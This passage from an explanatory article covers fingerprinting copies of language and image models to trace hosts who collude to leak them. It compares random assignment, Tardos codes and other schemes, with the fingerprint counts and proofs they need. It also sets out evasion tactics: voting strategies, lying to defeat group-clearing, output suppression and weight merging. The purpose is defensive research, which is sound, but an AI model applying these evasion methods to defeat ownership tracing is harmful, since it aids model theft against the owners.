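| Majority voting by three | 304 | 212 | 74 |
| Minority voting by three | 885 | 315 | 215 |
| Refusing on disagreement | 29 | 29 | 7 |

Of the three strategies, minority voting brings innocent copies closest to the guilty ones, but the highest score among the 2,045 innocent copies would still typically be about 260, well below 315. Although refusing leaves only 29 responses, all three guilty copies have all 29 of those fingerprints, which is very unlikely for an innocent copy.

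The choice of p matters. At p = 1/2, if three hosts used minority voting, guilty and innocent copies would have the same average score, M/4. *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates* (Nuida, 2010) points out the same weakness in simple scoring. If p is very small, hardly any fingerprints are in all three copies.

Because copies share fingerprints, each key works on about a quarter of them, so a key that leaks from one host can weaken audits of hundreds of others. An investigation also exposes many keys at once. A coalition of three hosts would find that its copies respond differently to about 1,130 of the 2,048 keys, and could add all of those to its list of known keys. If the owner treats every tested key as public, ten investigations would require about 20,000 fingerprints, or 5,000 in each copy.

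Further training does more harm here than in an ordinary audit, because a fingerprint is safe from comparison only if it survives in all three copies. If each copy kept 77 per cent of its fingerprints, the 29 shared ones would fall to about 23 if every copy lost the same ones, or 13 if the losses were independent. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues leave the study of further training combined with collusion to future work.

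The scoring rule also singles out a host every time, even if the service runs an unrelated model. A model that matched one key in ten by chance would give about 205 responses, and the highest-scoring host's copy would score about 70. A minimum score high enough to prevent this false accusation would also miss a coalition that refuses when its copies disagree, which scores only 29.

### How many fingerprints the proof requires

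Nasery, Hayase and colleagues prove that the method works against any strategy, provided that the coalition gives an answer whenever all its copies agree on it. Let F be the number of fingerprints that all c guilty copies have, and δ the acceptable probability of failure. The proof goes like this:

1. The coalition has to give the response to all F shared fingerprints, so every guilty copy gets at least F points.
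2. The coalition may also choose to give E other fingerprint responses. This can help it, because innocent copies get points for them too. Its best choice is to use fingerprints that only one of its copies has and to spread them evenly, so that each guilty copy gains only E/c points.
3. The hosts don't know which fingerprints are in other people's copies. An innocent copy therefore has each of the F + E fingerprints with probability p. If p = 1/(2c), the probability that it reaches F + E/c points is at most exp(−2(F/2 + E/(2c))²/(F + E)).
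4. With two or more hosts, this is largest when E = (c − 2)F. Even then, it is at most exp(−F/(2c)).
5. The probability that any of N copies catches up is at most N times as large. It is below δ/2 if F is at least 2c ln(2N/δ).
6. The average value of F is Mpᶜ. If the owner makes this average twice the number in step 5, the probability that F falls short is also below δ/2.

Putting p = 1/(2c) into step 6 gives

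M ≥ 4c(2c)ᶜ ln(2N/δ)

which grows as 2ᶜcᶜ⁺¹ log(N/δ). For 2,048 copies and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the numbers are:

| Hosts in the coalition | Fingerprints in total | Fingerprints in each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,650 | 410 |
| 3 | 33,500 | 5,600 |
| 4 | 847,000 | 106,000 |

The number of fingerprints needed for two or three hosts is within the record of 24,576 in one model, but the number needed for four hosts is more than four times that record.

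The proof is conservative. Against three hosts, it requires about 16 times as many fingerprints as the simulation did. A rough calculation using the simulation's safety margin suggests that protecting against four hosts would take about 25,000 fingerprints, with 4,800 in each copy, and that protecting against five would take about 385,000, with 62,000 in each. Four hosts may therefore be the practical limit.

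The proof guarantees only that the owner finds one member of the coalition. A host that joins but never lets its own copy affect an answer leaves no trace. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) describes this as a key drawback of collusion-secure codes in general.

### Narrowing down the suspects

Cheng and colleagues earlier proposed a method that clears innocent hosts in batches. Suppose three hosts are colluding and refuse to answer when their copies disagree. The owner divides the copies into four groups and makes four fingerprints, leaving each one out of a different group and putting it into every other copy. Three hosts can belong to at most three groups, so at least one group is innocent. All three guilty copies have the fingerprint that this group lacks, so the service gives that fingerprint's response and the owner can clear the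 whole group.

Each round clears about a quarter of the remaining copies. Finding all three hosts among 2,048 would take about 25 rounds and 100 keys. In practice the owner needs more fingerprints, because they must be in the copies before anyone knows which groups the earlier rounds will clear. Cheng and colleagues prepare random groupings in advance. The number of fingerprints then grows as (c² log N + c⁴ log c) log(1/δ), much more slowly than with random assignment. The method also works against majority voting by up to 2c − 1 hosts.

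But a coalition can defeat this method by lying. If it gives a fingerprint response that only two of its three copies know, the owner will wrongly clear a group that contains the third. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails against such a coalition, and they fall back on making separate fingerprints for every possible set of c copies. With 2,048 copies there are about 2.1 million pairs, so protecting against even two colluding hosts would take millions of fingerprints. Random assignment reduces that to about 1,650.

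### Collusion-secure codes

People faced this problem long before language models. *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) gives the example of a logarithm table with a few random errors in each copy. Buyers who compare copies can correct most of the errors, but not those that all their copies share.

In the late 1990s, Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed codes for marking copies of films and software. Their "marking assumption" was that colluders can change a mark only if their copies differ there. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (Laarhoven, 2019) reports that the number of marks in their codes grew as c⁴ log N, where c is the number of colluders and N is the number of copies. In 2003 Gábor Tardos reduced this to c² log N and proved that no code can have a number of marks that grows more slowly.

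A Tardos code improves on random assignment in two ways. Each fingerprint has its own secret probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and rare fingerprints count for more. In the version that Laarhoven and de Weger analyse, when the service gives the fingerprint's response to a key, copies with that fingerprint gain √((1 − p)/p) points and the others lose √(p/(1 − p)). If p is 0.1, copies with the fingerprint gain 3 points and the others lose a third of a point. If the service doesn't give the response, the signs reverse.

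An innocent copy scores zero on average, whatever the coalition does. The owner can therefore set a fixed threshold and accuse only the copies that score above it. This threshold also protects hosts when the service runs an unrelated model.

Laarhoven and de Weger prove that 23.79c² ln(N/δ) marks are enough for any coalition of two or more, where δ is the acceptable chance of accusing an innocent host. Tardos's own proof had 100 in place of 23.79. If an owner of 2,048 copies used fingerprints as the marks, with δ at 1 per cent, the numbers would be:

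| Hosts in the coalition | Fingerprints in total | Fingerprints in each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,160 | 580 |
| 3 | 2,620 | 1,310 |
| 4 | 4,660 | 2,330 |
| 10 | 29,100 | 14,500 |

In theory, an owner could handle ten colluding hosts within the 24,576 fingerprints that Llama-3.1-8B can hold. For two hosts, the code needs fewer fingerprints in total than random assignment but more in each copy.

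A code built for small coalitions can be shorter still. Nuida's code for three colluders needs 349 marks for a million users and a 0.1 per cent chance of error. By the same formula, about 200 marks would be enough for 2,048 copies and a 1 per cent chance of error, and each copy would carry about 100 of them. The code needs so few marks because its tracing method scores each copy separately and also searches for groups of three copies that could together have produced all the answers.

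Such a short code can tolerate few failed fingerprints. About 25 of the 200 fingerprints would appear in all three guilty copies. If further training erased even one of those, the guilty group could no longer account for every answer, and the method might rule it out. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) shows how to make codes tolerate a small fixed share of such errors while lengthening them only by a constant factor. Nobody appears to have tried any of these codes with language model fingerprints.

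### Must the coalition give the answer its copies agree on?

The marking assumption makes sense for software because, as *On the Fingerprinting Capacity Under the Marking Assumption* explains, someone who changes digits at random may break the program. Škorić and Michiels (2020), in *The Blob*, use this idea to protect pay-television decoders. Each customer gets a large table of random data. The decoder needs most of the entries to decrypt future broadcasts, but some serve only to identify the customer. Colluders can't tell these two kinds apart among the entries that match in all their copies, so they can't delete many without losing broadcasts.

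A language model's host can change an answer much more easily. Nasery, Contente and colleagues stopped every Perinucleus fingerprint they tested with output suppression, which works even if all the copies give the same answer. If every shared fingerprint fails, F is zero and neither random assignment nor a Tardos code can identify anyone.

Partial suppression is less damaging. With random assignment, it lowers F. If it stops half of the responses that all the copies agree on, the owner needs twice as many fingerprints, and if it stops 95 per cent, 20 times as many. For three hosts, stopping 95 per cent would raise the simulated figure from 500 in each copy to about 10,000. Tardos codes have to grow by more. According to Škorić and Michiels, if colluders can erase a share ε of the marks on which their copies agree, the code has to be 1/(1 − ε)² times as long. With half the marks erased, the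 code for three hosts grows from 2,620 fingerprints to about 10,500, and with 95 per cent erased, to more than a million.

Working with other hosts helps a host only if it can't reliably suppress every fingerprint alone, or if doing so harms its service. In the simulated case, each copy has about 500 fingerprints, but three hosts that refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree have only 29 left to suppress. Watermarks resist suppression better than separate pairs do, but it's unclear how well they would resist hosts that compare copies with different watermarks.

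### Merging the copies

Instead of running several copies, hosts can average the copies' weights into one model. For language models, this may not remove the fingerprints. Cheng and colleagues merged four models, each with its own 256 fingerprints. All 1,024 fingerprints still worked when the keys were in plain English, and 72 or 93 per cent worked when the keys were random tokens, depending on the merging method. If four hosts merged their copies this way, the remaining fingerprints would identify all four of them.

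Image models are more vulnerable. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) study models that hide a 48-bit identifier in every picture they make. With earlier methods, averaging two copies of a model scrambled the identifier and left the pictures looking good.

Their solution is to make averaging ruin the model. Before releasing a copy, the owner reorders and rescales some of its internal channels, flips some of their signs, and makes matching changes in the next layer so that the pictures stay the same. For example, one copy might multiply a signal by 2 and then by 0.5, while another multiplies it by −1 twice. Each copy leaves the signal unchanged, but averaging the two gives multipliers of 0.5 and −0.25, which together shrink the signal to an eighth of its size and reverse its sign.

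In a test on Stable Diffusion 2, merging two protected copies raised the FID from 23 to 79, where a higher FID means that generated pictures differ more from real ones. Fei and colleagues decided against collusion-secure codes partly because those codes may need more bits than a picture can carry, and partly because they identify colluders only after they have colluded.

The same trick could stop hosts from merging language models, but not from comparing answers. Each copy would still answer every query exactly as before, so the hosts could run their copies side by side and look for disagreements.
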